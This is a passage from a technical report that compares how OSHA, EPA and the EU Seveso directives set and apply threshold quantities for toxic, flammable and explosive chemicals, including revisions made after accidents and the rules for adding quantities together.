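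EPA's method was stricter for chemicals that had no published IDLH, for which the agency had to make an estimate. Methyl isocyanate, for example, would have ranked as more dangerous if NIOSH had never published an IDLH for it, because EPA would have used one tenth of the lethal concentration in rats, about 2 ppm.

But the old IDLH is only part of the explanation, and probably the smaller part. Lowering it from 20 to 3 ppm divides the index by about seven, while treating the chemical as a gas divides it by thirteen. With the lower IDLH, methyl isocyanate would probably have been in the 2,500-pound band with chlorine, still at ten times OSHA's figure for it. And if EPA had recalculated the whole ranking with NIOSH's 1994 values, chlorine's IDLH would also have fallen to 10 ppm, and methyl isocyanate would still have ranked as less dangerous than chlorine.

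Both differences lower OSHA's figure. With the dispersion assumptions described earlier, 250 pounds released over an hour gives about 4.6 ppm at 100 metres, so OSHA's figure implies a much stricter limit than 20 ppm. OSHA also did not allow for the time a liquid takes to evaporate. For this chemical, OSHA's assumption seems closer to what happened at Bhopal, where a reaction with water heated the tank's contents and the chemical did not have to evaporate from a pool.

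The toxicity estimate has since fallen further. NIOSH's *Immediately Dangerous to Life or Health (IDLH) Value Profile* (2016) bases its estimate on harm to pregnant animals and their offspring, adjusts the concentration to 3.6 ppm for a 30-minute exposure and divides it by an uncertainty factor of 30. The result is 0.12 ppm, less than a hundredth of the original value, but EPA's threshold is still 10,000 pounds.

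### Which chemicals belonged on the list

Public debate over EPA's 1993 proposal was as much about which toxic chemicals to include as about their thresholds. Because V is a poor measure of evaporation at normal temperatures, EPA needed a separate test to exclude liquids that would mostly stay on the ground. It proposed to list only chemicals with a vapour pressure of at least 0.5 mm Hg, compared with about 18 mm Hg for water.

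EPA had based its proposed vapor pressure cut-off of 0.5 mm Hg on toluene diisocyanate, which Congress had ordered it to list. Commenters objected that Congress had chosen toluene diisocyanate for its accident record, so its physical properties were no guide to what else belonged on the list. Several suggested a cut-off of 20 mm Hg but gave no basis for it. EPA accepted that its figure was too low and raised it to 10 mm Hg, arguing that below this level a site that responds promptly to a spill can probably limit how much evaporates.

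The new cut-off removed 18 chemicals, including aniline, benzyl chloride, acetone cyanohydrin and concentrated hydrogen peroxide. EPA checked their accident histories and production volumes and found no reason to keep them on the list. Raising the cut-off is easier to defend than choosing 10 mm Hg exactly, because evaporation increases steadily with vapour pressure and EPA did not identify anything special about that figure. EPA's argument also depends on a prompt response to spills, yet taking a chemical off the list removes the RMP duties that would make such a response more likely. That left the general duty clause and the 1986 planning law to cover these chemicals.

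Some commenters wanted to replace the separate tests for toxicity and vapour pressure with the Substance Hazard Index, the formula that OSHA had considered for newly developed chemicals. This index divides a chemical's vapour pressure by the concentration at which it is acutely toxic, so a higher score means more danger. They proposed listing every chemical that scored above 1,000. EPA's proposed list included 50 chemicals that OSHA's lacked, and applying this cut-off to it would have brought it much closer to OSHA's.

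EPA objected that a single ratio allows high volatility to make up for low toxicity. For example, a chemical that is a hundred times less toxic than another gets the same score if its vapour pressure is a hundred times higher. If applied to all chemicals in commerce, the index would include many that are far less toxic than anything on EPA's list. EPA also noted that nobody had explained the choice of 1,000, and that Delaware had applied the index only to chemicals already on other lists for their toxicity.

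These are good reasons not to use the Substance Hazard Index to build a list, but they do not apply to using it to rank chemicals already on one, a use EPA said suited it better. EPA's own method for setting thresholds works on the same principle, and the index distinguishes between liquids at normal temperatures better than V does.

Other commenters asked EPA to judge toxicity by the Emergency Response Planning Guidelines, emergency exposure limits that the American Industrial Hygiene Association was developing. EPA preferred animal data because they were available for many more chemicals and easier to verify than a committee's judgement. The point about coverage was fair, but EPA based the thresholds on the IDLH wherever one existed, and the IDLH is also a judgement, sometimes a worse one. OSHA's *Methyl Isocyanate* now gives 1.5 ppm as the association's most severe guideline level for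 that chemical.

The remaining dispute was over accident history. EPA had proposed sulphuric acid, phenol, parathion and nitrobenzene because of past accidents, although none of them evaporates readily. Industry commenters argued that EPA should disregard accidents in transit, accidents without deaths or injuries, and accidents that involved fire, high temperatures or reactions with other chemicals. EPA refused, saying that a tank car often holds a chemical in the same conditions as a storage tank, and that an evacuation can reveal a serious hazard even if nobody is hurt.

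Besides pointing out the confusion with oleum, commenters said that some of the recorded sulphuric acid injuries came from direct contact rather than from breathing vapour, and that no cloud of the acid had caused deaths or injuries off site. EPA maintained that contact injuries were relevant and that it could list a chemical with a low vapour pressure if the accident record justified it. But when it reviewed the record again, it found the evidence too weak to justify listing any of the four chemicals.

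Besides these four removals and the 18 caused by the new cut-off, EPA deleted methyl bromide, which another part of the Clean Air Act already covered as an ozone-depleting substance. It also moved vinyl chloride to the flammables list and added oleum. Together, these changes reduced the toxic list from 100 entries to 77.

### The higher ceiling and OSHA's quantities

The highest threshold EPA proposed was 10,000 pounds. In the final rule, it raised the maximum to 20,000 pounds and reassigned chemicals across the wider range, which increased the thresholds of 71 of the 77 chemicals. EPA explained that a wider range better reflects the differences between chemicals. This is true, but EPA could also have widened the range by lowering the minimum, as in 1986.

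The change also removed almost all the conflicts with OSHA's thresholds, although some commenters had supported EPA's lower figures, citing their experience with particular chemicals. EPA wanted a method it could also apply to chemicals added later, so it kept the ranking and changed only the weights. It could do this because the same order is compatible with many different sets of weights.

The single exception was methyl chloride. Under a separate rule, EPA gave any toxic chemical that was also highly flammable the lower of its two possible thresholds. Methyl chloride's threshold would have been 20,000 pounds based on toxicity, so EPA used the flammables threshold of 10,000 pounds, which is below OSHA's 15,000.

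EPA had also invited comments on calculating how much vapour would produce the IDLH at 100 metres, a method much like OSHA's. Few commenters supported it. Differences between sites had already been a reason not to use such calculations in 1986, and they also led EPA to reject locally adjusted thresholds.

### One threshold for flammables

EPA gave all 63 listed flammable substances the same threshold, 10,000 pounds, rather than ranking them. These are gases and liquids that meet the National Fire Protection Association's criteria for its highest flammability rating, a flashpoint below 73°F (22.8°C) and a boiling point below 100°F (37.8°C). EPA was concerned about vapour cloud explosions, in which escaped gas mixes with air and then ignites. It said that accident reports and modelling both supported the conclusion that more than 10,000 pounds could endanger the public, but it did not set out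 a calculation in the final rule.

Commenters argued for special treatment of the components of natural gas. Methane, for example, is lighter than air, so it tends to rise and disperse instead of collecting near the ground. EPA agreed that some situations are less hazardous than others but kept the same threshold for every substance. Its list is narrower than OSHA's flammables category and contains only substances that vaporise easily, so a uniform threshold is more reasonable than it was for crude oil. But the uniform threshold has the same weakness as OSHA's, since it treats methane and hydrogen the same as propane.

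### Changes since 1994

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review the list at least every five years, and anyone can petition for a change. A petitioner has to supply the evidence, and EPA has 18 months to respond. In 1994 the agency expected about eleven petitions a year.

The main early changes to the list narrowed its coverage. The 1994 rule covered hydrochloric acid solutions of 30% or more, but in 1997 EPA removed solutions below 37%. *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention; Amendments* (1998) removed explosives from the list and changed the treatment of flammable substances in gasoline. Neither amendment revised the ranking of the remaining toxic chemicals. EPA set the current thresholds for chlorine, acrolein and methyl isocyanate in January 1994, before NIOSH published its revised toxicity values.

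## How the Seveso quantities were set and changed after accidents

Negotiation shaped the Seveso quantities more than the American ones. The European Commission started with rough estimates in 1979, and the Community changed many of them over the following years. Lawmakers have since adjusted individual quantities, either after accidents or to limit the number of sites covered. Many of the quantities for flammable and explosive substances roughly follow a consultant's recommendations, but no published calculation explains those for toxic substances.

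### The estimates behind the first directive

Britain drafted threshold quantities before the European Community did. After the Flixborough explosion, an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards developed the ideas behind later British controls, according to *The Development of UK and European Major Hazards Legislation*. In 1978 the Health and Safety Commission, the British workplace safety body, published draft regulations that would have required companies to notify the authorities of large stocks, including 10 tonnes of chlorine or 100 tonnes of ammonia.

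Wilson's *Flixborough versus Seveso*, a paper from the Harwell Laboratory, illustrates how such figures could be calculated. Wilson looked for the quantity of each substance that could harm people across one square kilometre, an area he admitted was arbitrary. He rejected a fixed death toll as the measure because it would have required guesses about population density, evacuation and panic. For a toxic gas, he set the edge of the affected area where the concentration fell to twice the limit for occasional 15-minute exposures at work.

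This gave 10 tonnes for chlorine if the tank leaked through a hole above the liquid. If the whole tank disintegrated, perhaps 2 tonnes would be as dangerous. For explosions, it gave 2 or 8 tonnes of TNT, depending on how much blast damage Wilson accepted at the edge. His results were mostly close to the British draft and never differed from it by more than a factor of about five. He took this as a sign that officials had a similar area in mind, but it is not evidence that they calculated their figures the same way.

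The European Commission set the quantities in its *Proposal for a Council Directive on the Major Accident Hazards* (1979) after six meetings with national experts and talks with CEFIC, the European chemical industry's association. Where a substance has a figure in both the proposal and the British draft, the Commission's is exactly ten times the British one. The British draft had two levels of duty, a simple declaration and a detailed hazard survey, and the Commission may have multiplied by ten because the notification it wanted was more like the survey. It did not explain the factor, saying only that "estimates have been made" of the minimum quantities that should give rise to a major accident, and that it had restricted the scope so that notifications would not overwhelm the authorities. These aims conflict, because a quantity high enough to limit paperwork may be well above the minimum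 that can cause an accident.

Negotiations in the Council and the European Parliament took almost three years, according to the European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Seveso II general presentation and explanation of requirements*. The Community then amended the directive in 1987 and 1988, and the first amendment revised some of the quantities (Williams, 1992). The figures in force before the 1996 revision, listed in Smeder's *Substances covered by Part 1, Annex I, of the Seveso II Directive*, no longer followed the British pattern.

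| Substance (tonnes) | British draft, 1978 | Commission proposal, 1979 | First directive, as amended | Seveso II upper tier, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 10 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Phosgene | 2 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bromine | 40 | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| Hydrogen | 2 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Ethylene oxide | 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ammonium nitrate | 500 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Liquid oxygen | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

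The table leaves out the first directive's separate quantities for storage. No single principle explains all the changes. The large cuts for phosgene and chlorine and the increase for hydrogen would make sense if negotiators had come to see toxic gases as the greater threat, but the quantity for bromine, which is also very toxic when inhaled, went up.

### Hazard categories in 1996

The first directive relied mainly on a list of 180 named substances. Keeping the list accurate was scientifically difficult, and every addition could start a political argument. Seveso II therefore assigned quantities to categories that European labelling law already defined, such as "toxic" and "extremely flammable". It kept a list of about 50 named substances, mostly as exceptions. Wood (2009), in *The Seveso II experience in the application of generic substance criteria*, describes the main advantage as equal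 treatment, because the categories take no account of an industry's economic importance or its influence on policy. A substance that fits a category is covered even if it has not yet caused a serious accident.

A category needs one pair of quantities for all its members. Seveso II set the lower-tier and upper-tier quantities at 5 and 20 tonnes for very toxic substances, 50 and 200 tonnes for toxic ones, and 10 and 50 tonnes for extremely flammable ones. Two groups of consultants had tried to give such quantities a scientific basis. V. C. Marshall of the University of Bradford combined accident records with measures of severity in a 1985 report, and Wood could trace most of the flammable and explosive quantities more or less to his recommendations. G. Bello and colleagues concluded in 1989 that toxic substances required sophisticated dispersion models, whose results would vary with the chemical,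 weather, terrain and obstacles.

EPA had faced the same difficulty in 1986 and responded by ranking the chemicals. European lawmakers set quantities for the toxic categories anyway. Wood, who worked at the Commission's research centre, found "no clear explanation" for these quantities. She thought it plausible that experts had made a cautious estimate of the average minimum for several important chemicals, perhaps influenced by past accidents or the size of the smallest containers.

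Smeder recorded reasons for the named exceptions. As a toxic substance, chlorine would have had quantities of 50 and 200 tonnes, but lawmakers set them at 10 and 25 because it was widely used and had been involved in 11% of the accidents in the Community's database up to 1993. Bromine was classed as "very toxic", which would have meant 5 and 20 tonnes. Experts raised its quantities to 20 and 100 because they considered it less likely than chlorine to cause a major accident.

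Other exceptions had little to do with danger. The threshold for arsenic pentoxide, a wood preservative ingredient, rose from half a tonne to 1 and 2 tonnes because of arguments that the old figure would cover too many sites. Wood calls the reason for methanol's high quantities, 500 and 5,000 tonnes, "pragmatic" and the reason for ethylene oxide's "political". For liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which includes propane, the Commission proposed 50 and 200 tonnes instead of the category's 10 and 50 to avoid covering too many sites. Raising the quantities for LPG alone would have been unfair to companies that used other liquefied gases, so the final text applied the higher quantities to all liquefied, extremely flammable gases without their own entry.

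Smeder acknowledged that the quantities do not necessarily correspond to the smallest amount that can cause a major accident. Limiting the number of sites is reasonable if inspectors could not visit them all. But a threshold raised for that reason reflects how common a substance is as much as how dangerous it is, so a company just below it could still have a major accident.

### Baia Mare and the mining exclusion

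In January 2000 a dam burst at a tailings pond (a pond for ore-processing waste) at Baia Mare in Romania, spilling cyanide into the river Tisza. A similar dam had burst in 1998 at Aznalcóllar in Spain and poisoned the surroundings of the Coto Doñana National Park. Romania was not yet in the European Union, but even in a member state, Seveso II might well not have applied to such a pond, however much cyanide it contained.

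The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2001)624* (2001) describes how Seveso II's exclusions for mining and waste landfill could let operators avoid comparing the quantity of cyanide in a pond with a threshold. If the pond belonged to the same establishment as the mine, the operator could argue that the mining exclusion covered it. If it was miles away and counted as a separate establishment, the operator could argue that it was a landfill.

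Directive 2003/105/EC, which amended Seveso II in December 2003, narrowed both exclusions. It extended Seveso II to chemical and thermal processing of minerals, and to related storage and tailings facilities, if they hold dangerous substances above the qualifying quantities. Some of those consulted wanted to limit the change to metal ores, since both accidents had involved them. The Commission replied that extending the law step by step after each accident was contrary to the precautionary principle. It accepted, however, that ponds serving purely mechanical processing might remain outside, and proposed to cover them in a separate law on mining waste.

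### Enschede and the weight of a firework

On 13 May 2000 a series of explosions at S.E. Fireworks, a company that stored and assembled fireworks in the Dutch city of Enschede, killed 22 people and injured almost 1,000. The blasts damaged a wide area, including homes and a brewery with a large ammonia refrigeration system.

Seveso II already had two categories of explosives, one with quantities of 10 and 50 tonnes and the other with 50 and 200 tonnes. S.E. Fireworks had a licence for a large stock, yet the authorities could have judged that the directive did not apply to it. The directive did not make clear whether to count the gross weight of a firework or only the explosive inside. It also sorted explosives by how easily they ignite, which does not show whether a stack that catches fire will only burn or explode all at once.

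The European Union cited Enschede in the preamble to the 2003 directive as the reason to clarify and simplify the definitions of explosives. The new definitions used the United Nations transport classification, which sorts explosives by what happens when they go off.

| Quantities (lower / upper tier, tonnes) | Before 2003 | From the 2003 directive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 50 | More sensitive explosives | Divisions 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.6, which include mass explosion hazards and most display fireworks |
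| 50 / 200 | Other explosives and pyrotechnics | Division 1.4, mainly consumer fireworks |

If a company does not know how much explosive a firework contains, it now has to count the weight of the whole article. The threshold quantities did not change. Experts at a Commission seminar had recommended a third group for the most hazardous explosives, with quantities of 5 and 20 tonnes. The Commission intended to propose this group but dropped it after discussions with industry and a study of the member states' impact assessments.

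Better definitions would probably have brought S.E. Fireworks under the directive, and the Commission argued that duties such as emergency planning should then have helped to limit the harm. But the Dutch inquiry questioned whether the company had kept to its licence and whether officials had fully enforced it. A company that broke its licence might well have ignored the directive's limits too. Six member states, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, already had national rules for fireworks sites that went well beyond Seveso II, so the change mattered most in the others.

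### Toulouse and rejected ammonium nitrate

On 21 September 2001 an explosion occurred at the AZF fertiliser plant in Toulouse, France. The quantities held there had already made the plant subject to all the obligations of Seveso II. The Commission noted that the plant's closeness to inhabited areas had made the consequences worse, as at Enschede. To avoid delaying the amendments it was already preparing, the Commission made no change for ammonium nitrate in its proposal of December 2001, but promised to reconsider once it had the findings of the investigations.

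Pure ammonium nitrate is difficult to detonate, but it can form explosive mixtures with organic fuel, powdered metals and many other substances, so a product's composition matters as much as its weight. Seveso II had listed only two types, technical ammonium nitrate and fertiliser, with quantities kept from the first directive. After the Toulouse explosion, a workshop at the Commission's research centre recommended covering all ammonium nitrate products, including those with less than 28% nitrogen from ammonium nitrate (equivalent to 80% ammonium nitrate by weight).

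The 2003 directive raised the number of ammonium nitrate entries from two to four. *The Amendment Directive*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists the two new classes, one for fertiliser capable of self-sustaining decomposition and one for reject material. The same four entries appear in the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012).

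| Type of ammonium nitrate | Before 2003 (tonnes) | Current entries (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Compound fertiliser capable of self-sustaining decomposition | No separate entry | 5,000 / 10,000 |
| Fertiliser grade | 1,250 / 5,000 | 1,250 / 5,000 |
| Technical grade | 350 / 2,500 | 350 / 2,500 |
| Off-specification material, and fertiliser that fails the detonation test | No separate entry | 10 / 50 |

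Self-sustaining decomposition means that fertiliser heated in one place keeps breaking down after the heat source is gone. A standard United Nations trough test identifies it. Off-specification material includes batches the factory rejects and stock users return because it no longer meets the specification. Its composition may be uncertain, and the directive sets the same threshold quantities for it as for the more dangerous explosives.

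The 10-tonne threshold is very cautious compared with earlier evidence. Wilson had concluded that ammonium nitrate had exploded only when at least 250 to 500 tonnes were present, along with an impurity and a detonator or external heat, but he was generalising from a small number of accidents. The low threshold also now gives fertiliser depots holding well below 1,250 tonnes a reason to keep track of their rejects. The workshop had raised the possibility of higher thresholds for bagged products, which are less likely to become contaminated, but the four entries do not distinguish between bags and loose heaps.

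None of this would have changed the AZF plant's status. No threshold quantity could have dealt with the problem of nearby housing either. Seveso II addressed that in a separate article on land-use planning, which was meant to separate plants from homes over the long term.

### Carcinogens and public concern

The 2003 directive also changed the thresholds for carcinogens, though no accident had prompted this. In its 1979 proposal, the Commission had chosen these thresholds by analogy with the most toxic substances, and Seveso II used 1 kilogram for a short list of carcinogens. The Council asked for a review of the scientific basis. A group of experts could not confirm that any of the listed substances causes cancer after a single exposure, the kind an accident usually involves.

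The group worked out that "equivalence of harm" with other substances would justify quantities similar to those for very toxic substances, 5 and 20 tonnes. It recommended 0.5 and 2 tonnes instead because of public concern and the precautionary principle. Lawmakers accepted this and also added seven carcinogens to the list. The new lower-tier threshold was 500 times the old one but a tenth of what the group's comparison supported. This is one of the few cases where both the technical estimate and the allowance for public opinion are on record.

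### Reclassification and Seveso III

Because the categories depend on labelling law, a decision about a chemical's label can change which sites Seveso covers. Pentane, a common solvent, boils at about 35°C or 36°C, depending on the form and the test. A boiling point of 35°C made it "extremely flammable", which put a site with 50 tonnes in the upper tier. If the boiling point were taken as 36°C, pentane would have been only "highly flammable", and Seveso would have covered only sites with at least 5,000 tonnes. Its official classification was extremely flammable, though some safety data sheets classified it differently.

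Chromium trioxide, which electroplating firms use, caused a larger dispute. When the EU reclassified it from toxic to very toxic in 2004, its lower-tier quantity fell from 50 tonnes to 5. Some stakeholders argued that this could bring many electroplating sites under the directive that were not major hazards. Wood points out that even if they were right, nobody had the authority under Seveso II to change a substance's status without new legislation.

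The EU then replaced its whole labelling system with the 2008 regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP). CLP adopted the United Nations' global categories, which did not match the old ones. For example, part of the old "toxic if swallowed" class fell into the new Category 2 and part into Category 3. If lawmakers had treated both new categories as "toxic", some very toxic substances would have moved to higher quantities, and some substances previously classed as "harmful" would have come under the directive for the first time. The effect on scope was the key issue in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)781* (2010), which accompanied the proposal for Seveso III.

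Seveso III sets thresholds of 5 and 20 tonnes for substances in acute toxicity Category 1, and 50 and 200 tonnes for those in Category 2 and those in Category 3 that are toxic when inhaled. Substances in Category 3 for toxicity when swallowed count only if the data are too poor to classify them by either inhalation or skin contact. This is sensible because people in an accident are much more likely to breathe in a chemical than to swallow it. New named entries dealt with some of the remaining mismatches. Hydrogen sulphide, for example, has its own entry at 5 and 20 tonnes, the same quantities it had as a very toxic substance under Seveso II.

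The categories also determine how the directive treats newer industries. Hydrogen has its own entry, at 5 and 50 tonnes, and Wood attributes the low 5-tonne figure to hydrogen's accident history. Batteries had no entry in the annex at the end of 2020, so a battery warehouse could come under the directive only through the substances it held. The operator must provisionally assign waste and other materials outside the CLP regulation to the most similar category, judged by their accident potential under the conditions on site.

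### Excluding a substance under Article 4

Seveso II offered little relief to a site whose substance met the criteria but could not create a major-accident hazard. If an upper-tier site showed this, a member state could let it write a shorter safety report, but the site still had to accept inspections. A lower-tier site gained nothing because it had no safety report to shorten. By 2009 member states had approved only 12 of these derogations.

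Article 4 of Seveso III provides a way to remove a substance from the directive altogether. A member state that believes a substance cannot in practice cause a major accident notifies the Commission and gives its reasons, such as the substance's physical form or its limited ability to disperse. The Commission then assesses whether a dangerous release is possible in normal or reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions. If it concludes that no such release is possible, it can propose excluding the substance, but the European Parliament and the Council must pass the exclusion into law.

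The procedure only partly resolves the complaint about chromium trioxide. It allows for expert judgement about a substance, but it requires as much legislation as any other amendment and can't help an individual site that handles a dangerous substance unusually safely. The European Union's annex contained no exclusion of this kind at the end of 2020, which suggests that nobody had used the procedure successfully by then.

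### Five substances under the three regimes

The following table converts the American thresholds to tonnes.

| Substance (tonnes) | OSHA | EPA | Seveso lower tier | Seveso upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 0.68 | 1.13 | 10 | 25 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 4.54 | 4.54 | 50 | 200 |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 0.45 | 0.45 | 5 | 20 |
| Methyl isocyanate | 0.11 | 4.54 | None | 0.15 |
| Propane | 4.54 | 4.54 | 50 | 200 |

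For four of the five substances, Seveso's lower-tier threshold is roughly ten times EPA's. The difference is partly offset because Seveso's threshold applies to the total held across a site. Twelve separate ammonia systems of 4.5 tonnes each would bring a site under Seveso, although none would reach the OSHA or EPA threshold.

The remaining gap for toxic gases may partly reflect regulators considering different distances. OSHA's chlorine figure appears to come from a calculation of harm at 100 metres, while Wilson's 10 tonnes, which is also Seveso's lower-tier quantity, was based on assumed harm across a square kilometre. The reach of a toxic cloud grows more slowly than the quantity released, so a tenfold difference in quantity produces a less than tenfold difference in reach, but this still matters a great deal to people living 200 metres from the tank.

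The Seveso quantity for propane is higher than the American one largely because lawmakers adopted a higher quantity for liquefied gases to keep the number of sites down. The general Seveso category for flammable gases starts at 10 tonnes, only about twice the American figure. Ammonia has quantities of 50 and 200 tonnes because it has a named entry. Without that entry, it might have had the stricter 10 and 50 tonnes, because it is slightly flammable as well as toxic and the lowest applicable quantity normally counts.

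Methyl isocyanate is the exception to the pattern. Its Seveso quantity is 150 kilograms, close to OSHA's and about a thirtieth of EPA's, and any site that reaches it goes directly into the upper tier. Wood attributes the Seveso quantity to accident history, meaning Bhopal, whereas EPA derived its figure from a ranking of substances by toxicity and volatility. A plant with 2 tonnes would have all the Seveso duties in Europe but would be outside EPA's RMP rule.

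## What counts towards a threshold

The rules differ on which tanks an operator adds together before comparing its stock with a threshold. The OSHA and EPA rules count one process at a time, while Seveso counts the whole establishment and also combines different substances. A company can therefore sometimes avoid the American rules by moving its tanks further apart, but this rarely works under Seveso.

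### Process totals in the American rules

OSHA's 1990 proposal applied to "processes", in the plural, that involved a threshold quantity. Commenters asked whether this meant they had to add up the contents of every container at a plant, as well as amounts used over time. OSHA replied in a notice that November that it "did not intend that facilities aggregate quantities of covered chemicals" (quoted in OSHA 2007). It was concerned with the amount a plant could release at one point in time. OSHA thought that a plant holding more than a 1,000-pound threshold in total, but using the chemical in small quantities in different places, was unlikely to release it all at once.

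OSHA also asked how close together two stocks had to be to count as one. A few participants, including the Shipbuilders Council of America, wanted to add together all the amounts around the plant. The preamble doesn't give their reasons, but with a site-wide total, nobody has to judge whether one accident could involve two distant tanks. Most participants who discussed the issue, including Shell, opposed site-wide totals. OSHA agreed with them that smaller quantities in several processes carry less risk of catastrophe than a full threshold quantity in one.

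The final standard applies to "a process", which it defines as any activity involving a highly hazardous chemical, including its use, storage, manufacture, handling and movement on site. Interconnected vessels count as a single process, as do separate vessels close enough for the chemical to be "involved in a potential release". The definition does not specify a distance.

EPA adopted the same definition. Some commenters had asked it to use the total on site, as it does under the 1986 planning law, or average annual usage. EPA replied that a site's total may be spread among separate buildings and processes, so it does not necessarily represent what one accident could release. Annual usage is an even poorer guide, because a plant that receives 1,000 pounds a week uses about 50,000 pounds a year but may never hold more than one or two deliveries.

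This reasoning is sound, but it makes the threshold harder to apply, because inspectors who agree on what each tank contains may still disagree about which tanks belong to the same process.

The American rules also compare each toxic chemical with its own threshold. A process that holds 1,400 pounds of chlorine and 240 pounds of methyl isocyanate has more than 90% of OSHA's threshold for each, but both amounts are below the thresholds, so neither chemical brings the process under the PSM standard.

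### The Seveso summation rule

Seveso combines substances by adding up fractions. Under the European Union's summation rule, an establishment where no single substance reaches its qualifying quantity is still covered if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity of each substance on site and Q is its qualifying quantity. The operator does the calculation once with the lower-tier values of Q and once with the upper-tier values. The following table shows the result for a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 10 tonnes of bromine.

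| Substance | Held (tonnes) | Lower-tier quantity | Fraction | Upper-tier quantity | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 25 | 0.24 |
| Bromine | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 1.10 | | 0.34 |

The site is in the lower tier, although it has only 60% of the lower-tier quantity of chlorine and half that of bromine.

Suppose an American company divides the same 6 tonnes of chlorine equally among ten processes, far enough apart that no single accident could involve two of them. Each process has about 1,320 pounds, which is below OSHA's threshold of 1,500 pounds and EPA's of 2,500. In a single tank, the chlorine would be almost nine times OSHA's threshold and more than five times EPA's. In Europe, dividing it this way would leave the total at 1.10.

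The operator has to calculate separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the directive applies if any of the three reaches 1. The health sum covers toxic substances, the physical sum covers explosive, flammable and oxidising ones, and the environmental sum covers those dangerous to aquatic life. A substance with more than one kind of hazard counts in each relevant sum. For example, chlorine is toxic to people and dangerous to aquatic life, so it counts in the health and environmental sums.

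Named substances keep their own qualifying quantities in these calculations, while unnamed ones take the quantity for their category. The Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) gives the example of a site with x tonnes of chlorine and y tonnes of unnamed substances in acute toxicity Category 2, where the lower-tier health sum is x/10 + y/50. The group's answers come from discussions with the European Commission and are meant to make enforcement more uniform. However, they are not the Commission's official position, and only the European Court of Justice can settle what the directive means.

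Keeping the three sums separate is reasonable, because a toxic cloud and an explosion do harm in different ways, but the calculation then leaves out the risk of one hazard setting off another. A site with 40 tonnes of LPG and 4 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride has physical and health sums of 0.8 each, so it is outside the directive, even if the two tanks are side by side and an LPG fire could rupture the hydrogen fluoride tank.

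### The 2% rule

Under Seveso, an operator can ignore a quantity that is no more than 2% of the relevant qualifying quantity if its location means it cannot start a major accident elsewhere on the site. For chlorine, 2% of the lower-tier quantity is 200 kilograms. A cylinder of that size might not count if it is in an isolated building, but might have to if it is beside a large tank of flammable liquid.

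The Seveso Expert Group concluded that an operator can apply the rule to a small quantity in one location even if the site holds much more of the same substance elsewhere. Read literally, this seems to allow a company to ignore any number of small, isolated stores. The ten chlorine stores in the example above would be too large, at 600 kilograms each. But if the same chlorine were split among thirty properly isolated stores of 200 kilograms, each would be exactly at the limit, and the site's lower-tier sum would fall from 1.10 to 0.50. The group did not discuss such an extreme case. An authority might well reject it, and few sites would have room for thirty isolated stores.

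The rule applies only when deciding whether the directive covers a site. If it does, an upper-tier operator's safety report must still mention the small quantities and explain why they do not present a major-accident hazard.

### Short peaks and goods in transit

Seveso counts the maximum quantity "present or likely to be present" at any one time. The expert group found no exception in the directive for sites that exceed a qualifying quantity only briefly, such as for less than six months, so the directive can still apply to them. The group also suggested that a site whose stock temporarily falls below the quantity might prefer to keep complying, since it would otherwise have to resubmit its notification and safety report when the stock rose above the quantity again.

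According to the group, authorities may base the maximum quantity on anticipated quantities, tank capacities or the quantities in a permit, depending on the type of site and national practice. A company that keeps a large tank half full could therefore be above the threshold in one country and below it in another.

Warehouses raise a similar problem because their stock is always changing. The group considered one that stored 20 tonnes of substances in the most toxic category, for which the qualifying quantities are 5 tonnes for the lower tier and 20 tonnes for the upper. The operator claimed that 16 tonnes were in transit and so came under the directive's exclusion for transport. This would have left 4 tonnes and put the warehouse outside the directive. The group rejected the claim because 20 tonnes were there continuously, even if individual consignments came and went, and the building's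 purpose was to store dangerous substances. All 20 tonnes counted, which put the warehouse in the upper tier.

EPA made a similar distinction in 1994. It excluded storage incidental to transport but counted transport containers that were no longer under active shipping papers, so a company could not avoid the threshold by leaving chemicals in the containers they had arrived in.

### The same liquid in different conditions

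Storage conditions can matter as much as weight. Seveso has three sets of quantities for moderately flammable liquids, depending on whether a site keeps them in ordinary conditions, under hazardous pressures or temperatures, or above their boiling point. The expert group's example is a site that holds the solvent o-xylene in all three conditions. The fractions below are calculated from the directive's quantities.

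| Condition of the o-xylene | Held (tonnes) | Lower / upper-tier quantity | Lower-tier fraction | Upper-tier fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary storage | 5,000 | 5,000 / 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| High pressure and temperature | 10 | 50 / 200 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Above its boiling point | 5 | 10 / 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total | 5,015 | | 1.70 | 0.25 |

The group said the operator should treat the three portions as different substances, which puts the site in the lower tier. If the most dangerous condition had determined the threshold for the whole stock, 5 tonnes of hot liquid would have put the site at 100 times the upper-tier quantity. Where conditions fluctuate, the group advised operators to assume the most dangerous condition.

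### Mixtures

Many hazardous chemicals are present only in mixtures, which the three regimes count differently. EPA originally proposed to ignore a listed substance if it made up less than 1% of a mixture by weight. Most commenters on this cut-off thought it too low because a weak solution gives off little toxic vapour. EPA agreed that it could be too cautious. Its final rule kept 1% as the default but let operators exclude a more concentrated toxic mixture if they could document that the substance's partial pressure was below 10 mm Hg. Partial pressure is the part of a mixture's vapour pressure that comes from one ingredient. EPA had already used 10 mm Hg as the cut-off for deciding which toxic liquids to list.

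If the partial pressure reaches 10 mm Hg in only some parts of a process, the operator counts only the substance in those parts. EPA calculated the partial pressures itself for a few common solutions, and covered hydrofluoric acid at concentrations of 50% or more and nitric acid at 80% or more. It did not allow the partial-pressure exemption for oleum or toluene diisocyanate, because their vapor pressures are already below 10 mm Hg and the exemption would have removed them from the rule.

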